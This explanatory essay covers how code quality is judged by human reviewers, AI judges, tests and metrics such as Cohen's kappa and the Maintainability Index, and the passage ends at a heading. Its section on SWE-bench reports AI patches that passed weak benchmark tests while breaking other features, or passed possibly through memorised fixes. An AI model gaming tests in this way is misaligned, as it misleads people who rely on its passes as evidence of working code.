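# Judging software quality: why it is hard, and whether AI can do it better than typical human reviewers

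## What judges of code are asked to do and how their agreement is counted

Software quality is how well a program does its job and how easily people can continue to understand, correct and change it. Engineers call the second part maintainability. Most teams protect both through code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change and decides whether it is good enough to join the main code. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also given this work to language models. Judging quality is hard for both people and models because engineers can agree on everything a piece of code does and still disagree about whether it is good.

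Take an online shop that charges £5 to ship within the UK and £12 elsewhere, plus £1.50 for each kilogram above two, plus £8 for express delivery. This Python function computes the price:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg, country, express):
    return (5 if country == "UK" else 12) + max(0, weight_kg - 2) * 1.5 + (8 if express else 0)
```

The function works, and one reviewer approves it because the shop's whole price list is visible on a single line. Another wants named constants and a table of rates. The five numbers have no names, so whoever updates the express price will have to work out which one to change, and adding a rate for France will put a condition inside a condition in the opening bracket. Both reviewers have read the code correctly, but they are guessing differently about the function's future. If the prices never change, the extra lines are clutter. Published quality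 standards list maintainability among the properties of good software, but they don't specify how much of it a two-line function needs.

### Five tasks that all go by the name of judging code

A result about one of these tasks tells you little, by itself, about the others.

1. Deciding whether code is correct. The answer is yes or no, relative to a statement of what the code should do. The shop's rules fix the right price for every order, so here the question has an answer.
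2. Finding its defects. The answer is a list of places and explanations. A rater (any person or program that gives a verdict) can find three faults and miss a fourth, or sense that something is broken and fail to locate it. A careful reader of the shipping function might point out that "uk" in lower case gets the £12 rate. Whether that is a defect depends on where the country code comes from.
3. Rating quality on a scale, say maintainability from 1 to 5. Two people who would put ten programs in the same order can still give them different scores, because one person's 3 is another's 4.
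4. Choosing the better of two versions. This gets rid of the trouble with scales, but the winner may still be bad.
5. Deciding whether to merge, that is, to add the change to the main code. Much of this turns on facts outside the code: whether anyone wants the feature, whether another function already does the job. A maintainer, meaning a developer with authority to accept or refuse changes, can sensibly turn down excellent code and accept mediocre code that ends an outage.

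Code review mixes several of these. An author submits a patch (a proposed set of changes to existing code) to a project for review as a pull request. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers usually comment on particular lines and the author revises, in rounds that continue until the reviewers accept or reject the request or somebody closes it. Reviewers look for defects and take part in the merge decision, but they don't have to give a score out of five. The practice grew out of formal code inspection, which had meetings and assigned roles, and it also serves other purposes, such as spreading knowledge of the code through the team.

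A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the shipping function, a test could check that a four-kilogram express parcel within the UK costs £16. Tests are easy to repeat, and they show whether the code is correct for the inputs someone thought to include. They can't settle the disagreement above, because the one-line version and the version with named constants pass the same tests.

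An AI judge is a language model asked to rate, compare, accept or criticise code. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of such judges in software engineering. In its general definition, the model receives one or more items, the criteria to apply and, optionally, a reference solution. It returns a score, a ranking or a choice, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. AI judges are attractive mostly because human evaluation takes so much time, specialist knowledge and money. In a survey cited by the review, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly for those reasons. The review also points out that models don't get tired, though this doesn't show that their judgements are accurate.

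### Review as the bottleneck

All this mattered less before AI sped up the writing of code. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported in October that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming tool.

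*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, AI tools were writing about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, though this measure misses code that works but is very hard to maintain.

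Using data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that coding agents (AI tools that carry out long programming tasks semi-autonomously) raised the lines of code written by 30% and pull requests by 23%. They found no statistically significant rise in finished work items. They attribute the gap to review, which took longer and sent more changes back for revision.

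Newman and colleagues studied the same pressure from the reviewers' side. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational from July 29 to August 21, 2026. The paper doesn't name the company but calls it "our company"; three of its four authors work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the work as an intern there. The survey split respondents into branches, so only 322 were asked whether their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Of those, 71% agreed and 14% disagreed. In the terms used above, these reviewers are moving away from defect-hunting and toward the merge decision, meaning whether the change is the right one at all. More than half (56%) said they now spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem.

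Interviewees gave two sorts of reason for the shift. Some trusted AI review to clear away small errors, which freed them for larger questions, and others said they had no choice. One interviewee said, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review." Compared with the time before AI-assisted authoring, oversized changes had become more frequent for 60% of respondents and less frequent for 13%. Reviews less thorough than the respondent wanted had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%, and authors who couldn't explain their own changes had become more frequent for 49% and less frequent for 26%.

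At this company, 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing, and 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse. Yet no measure of AI use was associated with less difficulty in keeping up with the volume of reviews. Those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it. And 54% said the AI's comments missed at least one important issue at least half the time. These are opinions from the 9% of invited developers whose answers the study could use. The study did not measure the quality of any review, so it cannot show whether the AI's verdicts were good.

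Companies are already using AI to review code without waiting to learn whether it does so better than people. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced beta tools that let agents approve changes as well as comment on them, while warning that they may miss bugs and security holes.

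### Counting agreement

In daily practice, disagreement between reviewers mostly goes unseen because only one person reviews the code. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, audited about 500 pull requests from one open-source team and found that 92% had exactly one human reviewer. To measure agreement, researchers have to give the same code to several raters and prevent them from discussing it until all have judged it. The teaching page *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability* says the most common mistake in such studies is discussing items beforehand, because the raters' agreement then comes from the discussion.

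Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 patches.

| | B accepts | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| A refuses | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 70 of the 100 patches, so their percent agreement is 70%. Much of that agreement could arise by chance. Each reviewer accepts 65% of patches. If each accepted patches at random at that rate, independently of the other, both would accept 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% of patches and both would reject 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25%, for an expected agreement of 54.5%.

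Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the part of the distance from chance to perfection that the raters actually covered. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_c$ for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c} = \frac{0.70 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} \approx 0.34$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. On the scale in *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a kappa below 0.4 counts as poor and one from 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial, but these cut-offs are conventions and vary between scales.

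Kappa can be confusingly low when almost all items get the same verdict, even if reviewers rarely disagree. Suppose another pair of reviewers works on a project where nearly every patch is acceptable. They both accept 88 patches, both refuse 2, and split on 10, five each way. They agree 90% of the time, far more than the first pair. But each accepts 93% of patches, so chance agreement is already 87%. Their agreement could exceed chance by at most 13 percentage points, and it exceeds it by only 3, so kappa is 0.23.

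Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe a real case from veterinary medicine in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, and nearly all of those verdicts were "yes". Kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that half of the agreed verdicts were "yes" and half were "no", while keeping the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

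Ignoring the low kappa as an artefact would be a mistake. In the invented project above, the two reviewers rejected 12 patches between them, but agreed on rejecting only two. Their 90% agreement is mostly about patches they both approved, which are the easy cases if the point of review is to stop bad code. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on each verdict separately; for the dogs it was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no". *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that one verdict may dominate because the items really are alike or because one rater leans that way, and kappa alone can't distinguish a healthy project from a reviewer who approves everything. For the same reason, kappas from two studies with different shares of good code are not directly comparable.

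Research on code often uses two relatives of Cohen's kappa. Fleiss's kappa is for panels of more than two raters. It takes the share of rater pairs that agree on each patch (two acceptances and one refusal make one agreeing pair out of three), averages this over all patches, and then corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle missing verdicts and weight disagreements by size, which makes it the better choice for quality scores. A 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, but Cohen's basic kappa would count the two as equal.

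None of these numbers shows that the raters are right. The first pair agreed on 70% of the patches. If each patch has a true answer, exactly one of the two raters is wrong on each of the 30 patches where they split. On the other 70, they are either both right or both wrong, and the table doesn't show which. Their average accuracy could therefore be anything from 15% to 85%. Disagreement limits how accurate raters can be on average, but high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because raters can share a blind spot. If ten reviewers had approved the AI-written fix that an interviewee of Newman and colleagues described, they would have agreed perfectly and all been wrong. The fix solved its problem but damaged the way everyone views mail "like 99% of the time", and the team noticed only after the change was in.

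### Scoring verdicts against a yardstick

Finding out who is right requires something to score the verdicts against, such as a list of known bugs. Suppose a set of patches contains 20 known bugs, and a reviewer reports 30 bugs, of which 12 are real. Precision is the share of reports that are correct (12 of 30, or 40%). Recall is the share of real bugs that the reviewer found (12 of 20, or 60%). Either score is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A reviewer who flags every line gets perfect recall but low precision, and one who reports only the single bug they are sure of gets the reverse.

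F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 0.48. It is low if either part is low. But a judge can still score well on F1 without distinguishing good patches from bad ones. If half of all patches are bad, a judge that labels every patch bad has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67.

Precision, like kappa, depends on the share of bad code. If a judge catches 80% of bad patches and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, 89% of its alarms are correct when half the patches are bad, but only 30% are correct when one in twenty is bad. Developers who get that many false alarms will probably stop reading them.

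AUC, short for area under the curve, avoids this dependence. It applies to judges that return a score, such as a risk from 0 to 100. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad patch gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The calculation uses no cut-off between "accept" and "refuse", but a team that wants to act on the scores still has to pick one. If a judge with a good AUC scores every patch above 80, a team using a cut-off of 50 will refuse them all.

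## What makes software good, and how much of it tests and metrics capture

Computing any of these scores requires patches that somebody has already sorted into good and bad. Software buyers also had to tell good software from bad. In 1977 McCall and colleagues built a model that let a customer assess a product while a contractor was developing it, according to *Measurement Frameworks and Standards*. The model starts with broad quality factors, such as reliability and maintainability, and refines each one into narrower criteria. The lowest level consists of metrics, the numbers people can collect. Barry Boehm's model from the same era has a similar tree structure, which many later models copied.

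A tree like this is attractive because it breaks maintainability, which nobody can measure directly, into things that are easy to count, such as lines of code. But Pizka and Deißenböck, in *How to effectively define and measure maintainability*, argue that these trees mix things people do to a program, such as modifying it, with properties of the program, such as its structure. Boehm's tree joins the two with a line that could mean "is part of" or "makes easier". Without knowing which, nobody can combine the scores at the bottom into a meaningful score at the top. The trees also leave out the people who do the maintenance, and Pizka and Deißenböck point out that a program's readability depends mainly on the reader's skill.

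In 2003 the same two researchers surveyed German software organisations. Of 47 respondents, 60% called maintenance a significant problem, but only 20% specifically checked for maintainability during quality assurance. Their checks had little in common, with some limiting the number of lines per method and others looking for descriptive names or a particular architecture.

### The international standard

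The current reference is ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose 2023 edition divides product quality into nine characteristics. India adopted the text unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). In brief, the characteristics are:

| Characteristic | What the product can do |
|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Provide functions that meet users' stated and implied needs |
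| Performance efficiency | Work within set limits on time and resources |
| Compatibility | Exchange information with other products, or share an environment with them |
| Interaction capability | Let people complete tasks through its interface |
| Reliability | Keep working for a set period without interruptions or failures |
| Security | Protect data, limit access to those with authority, and resist attack |
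| Maintainability | Let its intended maintainers change it effectively and efficiently |
| Flexibility | Adapt to new requirements, uses or surroundings |
| Safety | Avoid states that endanger life, health, property or the environment |

Safety is new in this edition. Interaction capability used to be called usability, and flexibility used to be called portability.

Maintainability is the only one of the nine that the standard links solely to the people who maintain the product. Customers don't notice it, at least until a change they have asked for takes six months. It has five parts:

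- Modularity: a change to one component has little effect on the others.
- Reusability: people can use the same piece in more than one system.
- Analysability: people can work out what a change would affect, why something failed, or which part to modify.
- Modifiability: people can change the product without adding defects or making it worse.
- Testability: people can design and run a feasible, objective test of whether it meets a requirement.

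These parts help explain the argument over the one-line shipping function. One reviewer likes seeing the whole price list at once, which is an argument for analysability. The other wants names for the five numbers to make the next price change easier, which is an argument for modifiability. Both can cite the same characteristic in the same standard.

The definition also refers to the *intended* maintainers. Code full of advanced mathematics may be easy for a team of physicists to maintain but very hard for web developers who inherit it. A rater who doesn't know who will maintain the code has to guess how maintainable it is.

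### Five meanings of quality

The word "quality" caused trouble long before anyone applied it to code. Garvin (1984), in *What Does “Product Quality” Really Mean?*, found that philosophers, economists, marketing scholars and operations researchers were all studying it from different starting points. He sorted their definitions into five approaches. Kitchenham and Pfleeger applied them to software in 1996, and Tian (2007), in *Software Quality Engineering*, sums up their versions in a few words each. Applied to the shipping function, the five go roughly like this:

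- Transcendent: people recognise quality without being able to define it. An experienced engineer dislikes the long line on sight.
- User-based: quality is fitness for purpose. Customers see the right price at the checkout.
- Manufacturing-based: quality is conformity to a specification. The function follows the shop's written rules.
- Product-based: quality consists of properties of the thing itself, such as how many branches the function has.
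- Value-based: quality has to be worth what it costs. An afternoon spent tidying up the function pays off only if somebody will change it later.

Much of the confusion about judging code comes from switching between different senses of quality without noticing. A test checks code against a specification, a code metric measures properties of the text, and a maintainer deciding whether to merge a patch is often asking about its value. The three assessments can all be correct for the same patch and still point to different decisions.

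ISO/IEC 25010 also distinguishes three ways to look for quality. People can inspect the code and documents without running anything, test how the program behaves on a computer, or observe what happens when people use it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text uses menus as an example. A designer can check that the menus follow published guidelines, then test whether people can operate them, then see whether people get their work done. Each stage influences the next, so an early inspection can help predict later results.

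A code reviewer usually sees the code, perhaps with some test results, and can only predict how well the software will work for its users. A shipping function could be beautifully written and return the right price within a millisecond, while customers abandon their baskets because the page shows the delivery charge only at the last step.

### When one improvement spoils another

Many changes make code better by one criterion and worse by another. Suppose a reviewer asks for some error handling in the shipping function:

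```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg, country, express):
    if weight_kg <= 0:
        raise ValueError("Weight must be above zero")
    if country not in COUNTRIES_SERVED:
        raise ValueError("Unknown country: " + country)
    return (5 if country == "UK" else 12) + max(0, weight_kg - 2) * 1.5 + (8 if express else 0)
```

An order from "uk" in lower case now causes an error instead of charging the customer an extra £7 without warning. But the function is three times as long. If the order form only lets customers pick a country from a menu, the second check guards against something that can't happen, and everyone who reads the code later will have to work that out.

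Speed and clarity conflict in much the same way. Say the shop moves its prices into a database, and looking them up slows down every page. A programmer fixes this by keeping recently looked-up prices in memory. Pages load quickly again, but the program is harder to change safely, because anyone who changes a price must also remember to clear the stored copy, or some customers will keep seeing the old price.

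To turn such trade-offs into a single score, someone has to decide how much each criterion counts. Suppose the fast version gets 9 out of 10 for speed and 5 for maintainability, while the simple version gets 6 and 7. With equal weights, the fast version wins by 7.0 to 6.5. If maintainability counts double, the simple version wins by 6.7 to 6.3, even though the code and the individual scores are the same.

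ISO/IEC 25010 doesn't assign weights to its quality characteristics. It leaves priorities to the context, meaning who uses the system, what they want from it, and the human and technical setting in which it runs. That's sensible, because a checkout page during a Christmas sale and a report that one accountant runs each month shouldn't have the same priorities. It also means that nobody can derive an overall score from the standard alone. Equal weights are a choice too, and few teams would defend that choice if they had to write it down. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25023, offers example measures for the characteristics, but measures can't settle the priorities either. A draft from ISO (2026) brings that standard into line with the 2023 model.

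### What developers call good code

DX's *Characteristics of Code Quality* summarises a study in which Börstler, Bennin and colleagues interviewed 34 developers, teachers and students about what code quality meant to them. Of the 116 references to defining properties, readability and structure came up most often, and 82% of interviewees mentioned at least one of the two. When asked how to improve code, interviewees again named structure and readability most, and many added documentation. They raised the same themes when explaining what they liked or disliked about specific pieces of code.

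Most of this falls under maintainability in the standard, mainly its subcategories analysability and modularity. So a developer and a customer who both complain about "quality" may mean different things.

The consensus is also weaker than it looks. Interviews show which words people use, but two engineers can both put readability first and still disagree about whether the shipping function is readable. One reader of the DX newsletter commented that people want different things from the same code. Someone hunting for a bug likes plenty of intermediate variables to inspect, someone trying to understand the program wants a clear structure, and the author may just want to get something working. In the shipping function, separate variables for the basic, weight and express charges would immediately show someone hunting for a bug which part of a price was wrong, but would give the reviewer who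 liked the single line three more names to keep track of.

DX concludes that asking developers is the only reliable way to find out whether code is readable and well structured. The interviews don't support a claim that strong, because they show only what people say they value, not whether code with those properties is easier to change.

### Why passing the tests isn't enough

Tests look like a way out of all this, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Suppose the shop wants to charge a basic £9 for France instead of £12, and a programmer adds this line at the top of the original function:

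```python
    if country == "France": return 9
```

The test for this change checks that the price for sending a one-kilogram standard parcel to France is £9. It passes, and so do all the old tests for other countries. But the new line skips the charges for weight and express delivery, so the shop will charge £9 for a four-kilogram express parcel to France that should cost £20.

Benchmarks for AI programmers grade patches in much the same way. The best known, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the model gets the code as it was before the fix and the users' description of the problem. Its patch must then pass the tests that failed because of the bug, without breaking the ones that already passed. These tests come from the test files that the original developers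 changed along with their fix, so the benchmark doesn't run the rest of the project's tests.

Some patches exploit that gap, intentionally or not. Wang and colleagues, cited by Brand and Denain, ran the projects' full test suites and found that some AI patches that had passed the benchmark broke other features. They also judged that even the full suites might miss some bugs. Maintainers may not want even a patch that works perfectly, as the evaluator METR found when it showed them passing AI patches.

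These tasks don't test design much in any case. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer could do about 90% of them in under an hour. The original fixes changed an average of 14 lines in the second-easiest group and five in the easiest, which leaves little room to make a program hard to maintain.

Adding stricter tests can cause correct code to fail. A test that expects the error message "Unknown country: FR" will fail a correct function that returns "We don't deliver to FR". Brand and Denain warn that tests which only the original human patch can pass make a task harder, or even impossible, for everyone else.

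OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* shows how common such faults are. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that it had earlier recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and several model attempts for each of the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

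The faults fall into four main groups:

- The tests demand details that the instructions never mention, so correct patches fail.
- The instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- The instructions point toward the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- The tests check too little, so incomplete patches pass.

Only the last of these faults lets bad work through. The engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Most of the other faults cause good work to be rejected. Anyone who equates "passed" with "good" will therefore sometimes penalize a model for a sound patch and sometimes credit it for a bad one, and these errors don't cancel out neatly.

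The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The new score is higher than the share of working tasks, whichever count of broken ones is right. By the engineers' count, 66% of tasks were sound, so the top model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little can't easily explain all of those passes. The model probably passed some by guessing unstated details correctly or by having seen the original fix during training.

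According to OpenAI, the problem arises because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and never meant them to define every acceptable solution. Human review beforehand doesn't reliably catch such tests. Three annotators assessed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, and the process removed more than two thirds of the tasks, yet Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of those remaining were flawed. OpenAI later concluded that the benchmark had fundamental design and contamination problems and no longer usefully measured progress in coding. After the audit, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

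### Turning code into numbers

Tests provide almost no information about how easy code is to change. People use code metrics, which are numbers computed from the code's text, to try to measure this without asking anyone's opinion. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) cites a review that found almost 300 such metrics in papers from 2010 to 2015.

Cyclomatic complexity, devised by Thomas McCabe, measures how much a program branches. For a single function, it's the number of decision points plus one. The original shipping function has two, for the country and express delivery, so its complexity is 3. The version with error handling scores 5. Microsoft's rationale for the metric is that code with a more complex flow needs more tests to cover it and is harder to maintain. But the count depends on how the programmer writes a decision. The weight rule also decides whether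 to charge for extra kilograms, but it uses `max`, which isn't counted as a decision point. Writing the rule with an `if` would raise the complexity from 3 to 4.

Halstead volume measures the amount of code in symbols instead of lines. It counts operators, such as `+` and `if`, and operands, such as names and numbers. If $N$ is the total number of symbols and $n$ is the number of different ones, then

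$$HV = N \times \log_2 n$$

A function with 200 symbols, 32 of them different, has a volume of 200 × 5 = 1,000. If 64 were different, the volume would rise to 200 × 6 = 1,200, since a reader has more to keep track of.

Borg and colleagues cite research in which lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead volume each correlated only weakly, at best, with maintainability. Several commercial tools therefore combine many measurements into one grade.

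SonarQube, a widely used tool for checking code automatically, grades code by how long its problems would take to fix. It estimates the repair time for each violation of its rules, then divides the total by the estimated time to write the whole file, assuming 0.06 working days (about half an hour) per line. The result is the debt ratio ("technical debt" is programmers' term for shortcuts that make later work harder). A ratio of up to 5% gets an A, up to 10% a B, up to 20% a C, up to 50% a D, and anything higher an E.

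A 100-line file might need three hours of repairs and take an estimated six days, or 48 working hours, to write. The ratio of repair time to writing time is then 6.25%, and the file gets a B. Adding 100 lines of clean code lowers the ratio to 3.1% and raises the grade to an A, although every original flaw remains. The repair times are also doubtful. Borg and colleagues cite studies by Lenarduzzi and colleagues that found them inaccurate and generally too high.

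Code Health, a tool from the company CodeScene, focuses on how hard code is for a person to understand. It looks for code smells, patterns that often indicate poor design, such as duplicated code or a class that does too much. For Java, it checks for 25 smells and combines the results into a score from 1 to 10. Files scoring 9 or more count as healthy, and those below 4 trigger an alert.

In earlier research on large commercial projects, CodeScene's researchers found that alert files had 15 times as many defects as healthy ones and took 124% more time to change. Those differences are large, but CodeScene sells the metric. The figures also don't show how many of the extra defects, or how much of the extra time, the smells caused. A file that handles the hardest part of a business is likely to be both messy and buggy, and it might stay buggy even after a thorough cleanup.

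### The Maintainability Index, worked through

The Maintainability Index is useful to study closely because its whole formula is public. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister introduced it in 1992 to help the computer company Hewlett-Packard predict how hard an unfamiliar program would be to maintain. According to the software company NDepend, they fitted the formula to a set of systems written in the languages C and Pascal. Microsoft later adapted it for Visual Studio, its programming environment, dropping the original's term for comments. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) gives this version, where HV is Halstead volume, CC is cyclomatic complexity and LoC is lines of code:

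$$MI = \max\left(0,\ (171 - 5.2 \ln HV - 0.23\, CC - 16.2 \ln LoC) \times \frac{100}{171}\right)$$

The original scale had a maximum of 171 and no minimum. Microsoft found that code scoring near zero was already clearly hard to maintain, so it counted all negative scores as zero and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 100.

Consider a function with a Halstead volume of 1,000, a complexity of 10 and 50 lines:

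$$(171 - 35.9 - 2.3 - 63.4) \times \frac{100}{171} \approx 41$$

If the length doubles to 100 lines and nothing else changes, the last deduction grows from 63.4 to 74.6 and the index falls by 6.6 points, to about 34. Adding 49 branches would lower it by the same amount. For functions of ordinary size, the index mostly measures length.

Adding the two error-handling checks to the shipping function lengthened it from two lines to six, and the added length alone lowers its index by more than ten points. A team that rewarded programmers for a high index would therefore discourage them from adding such checks.

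Both results in the worked example are "green", which covers scores from 20 to 100. Yellow covers 10 to 19 and red covers 0 to 9. If volume and complexity grow in proportion to length, the function stays green until it has about 190 lines and a complexity of 38, which many reviewers would find alarming. Microsoft set the limits this low on purpose because it wanted to be highly confident that red code had a problem, and it accepted that other bad code would be missed. On that reasoning, green means only that the code didn't score low enough to be flagged. Yet Microsoft's current documentation describes green code as having "good maintainability", a much stronger claim that the choice of limits doesn't support.

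The formula has a more basic weakness too. Here is the original shipping function with different names:

```python
def f(a, b, c):
    return (5 if b == "UK" else 12) + max(0, a - 2) * 1.5 + (8 if c else 0)
```

It has the same number of lines, branches and symbols as before, so it gets the same index. A version that charged £15 per extra kilogram instead of £1.50 would also get the same index. The formula doesn't measure whether names make sense, whether prices are right, or whether another function already does the same job. It also leaves out tests, which make code safer to change. When a reader asked Microsoft about that in 2007, an employee liked the idea of including test coverage in some metric, but doubted that more tests make code more maintainable, since complicated code also means more tests to update. Microsoft advises that people can switch off the warning for a low index if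 they consider the code maintainable despite its size.

Pizka and Deißenböck add that some of what matters is outside the code, such as the team's skills and how often people leave. More flexibility isn't always better. They point out that writing the shortest possible program and rewriting it when requirements change may take less work than preparing for changes that never come, which is the argument for leaving the shipping function alone.

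Their own alternative lists facts about a system and records which maintenance activities each fact affects. In practice the list grew to at least 250, including the state of the stored data and the documentation. Tools can collect some of these facts and people have to judge others, but two of the most helpful were simple measurements of how much code was duplicated and how many `if` statements there were per thousand lines. Well-structured systems typically had 20 to 30 `if` statements per thousand lines, while some old ones had 60 to 100 because programmers in a hurry had kept adding exceptions. The detailed results are confidential, so outsiders can't check how well the method worked.

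Pizka and Deißenböck also wrote that software inherently can't analyse meaning, such as whether documentation is useful or a data structure suits its purpose. That fairly described the tools they had, but a language model can read `f(a, b, c)` and flag the names as uninformative, as a colleague would.

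## How consistently experienced engineers rate the same code

Almost any colleague would object to `f(a, b, c)`, but most code is less clear-cut. *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020) collected 1,976 ratings of Java classes (each a single file of code here) from 70 professionals. The classes came from five open-source and four commercial projects. The raters were software engineers, quality analysts and researchers from three universities and from companies including BMW, Airbus, Facebook and Oracle. Of the classes they rated, 519 received the three valid ratings required for the final dataset.

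Each rater saw one class at a time, with its location in the project but no metrics and no other files. They could therefore judge whether the names made sense, but not whether another class already did the same job. They answered five questions about each class: whether it was easy to read, whether its meaning was clear, whether it was complex, whether it should be split up, and whether it was maintainable overall. Schnappinger and colleagues used a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option, so that everyone had to lean one way.

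### How far apart the professionals were

The dataset contains 2,872 pairs of ratings in which two people judged the same class. In 73.4% of the pairs, the raters differed on at least one question, though the difference could be as small as "strongly agree" against "weakly agree". To find more serious disagreements, Schnappinger and colleagues added up the differences over all five questions, counting each step on the scale as 1. They called a total above 5 significant dissent, because the raters were then more than one step apart per question on average. There were 493 such pairs, or 17.2%. In 36 pairs the total was above 10, out of a possible 15.

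Two experts answered five questions about the same class, with the answers numbered from 1 to 4. One gave 1, 1, 3, 4, 1 and the other gave 4, 3, 1, 1, 4, a total difference of 13 out of a possible 15. The class mixed simple methods with complex ones and had unhelpful variable names but good documentation. Schnappinger and colleagues thought there were arguments for both sides on every question.

The 17.2% depends on the cutoff for counting a pair of raters as disagreeing, and that cutoff has some odd effects. Suppose two raters give the same answers to the first four questions, but one strongly agrees that the class is maintainable and the other strongly disagrees. Their answers differ by a total of only 3 steps, so the pair doesn't count as disagreeing, although they would give a manager opposite advice. A pair also doesn't count if one rater is exactly one step harsher than the other on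 every question.

The figure also isn't corrected for chance, and some of the agreement was easy to reach because most of the code was good, with 78% of the classes labeled maintainable in the end. If two raters ignored the code, each drew a verdict at random in the same proportions as the final labels for overall maintainability, and applied it to all five questions, they would show significant dissent about 27% of the time. The professionals did better than this rough baseline, but not overwhelmingly so.

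Raters from one company disagreed significantly in only 9.9% of their pairs. They may have shared habits, or known the kind of software they were rating. No other group of raters showed the same effect, and there were too few ratings per class to tell which explanation was right.

### Turning three opinions into one label

The raters never met to discuss their differences, so Schnappinger and colleagues calculated a consensus label for each class. They adapted a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for a similar problem: several clinicians diagnose the same patient, and nobody knows the true diagnosis. It works like this:

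1. Give each rating a starting weight. Ratings that someone made faster than average got less weight, and extremely fast ones dropped out. So did contradictory ones, such as calling a class easy to maintain but unreadable, unclear and highly complex.
2. Combine the weighted ratings into a provisional verdict on each class, in the form of a probability for each of the four answers.
3. Compare each rater's answers with the provisional verdicts to estimate how often that rater is wrong.
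4. Recalculate the verdicts, giving more say to raters with fewer errors. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle, then take the most probable answer as the label.

In a simplified case with only two possible answers, Ann has been right 90% of the time by the method's estimate, and Bob and Cem 60% each. Ann calls a class maintainable, while Bob and Cem disagree. If the class is maintainable, the probability of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it isn't, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Assuming both possibilities were equally likely at the start, the probability that the class is maintainable is 0.144 ÷ (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, so Ann's answer outweighs the other two.

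This makes sense for a disease, which the patient either has or doesn't have, but it's less convincing for maintainability. An engineer with unusual but sound standards disagrees with the majority just as a careless one does, and the calculation gives both less weight. The estimates also rest on little data, since the average participant rated only 28 classes. Researchers have since used these labels to test metrics and train programs, so any taste that most of the 70 raters shared has carried over into that work.

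Schnappinger and colleagues chose not to give experienced raters a higher starting weight. Spammers could lie about their experience, and the team's industrial partners had said that long experience doesn't necessarily make someone a more reliable judge.

### Split votes in real code review

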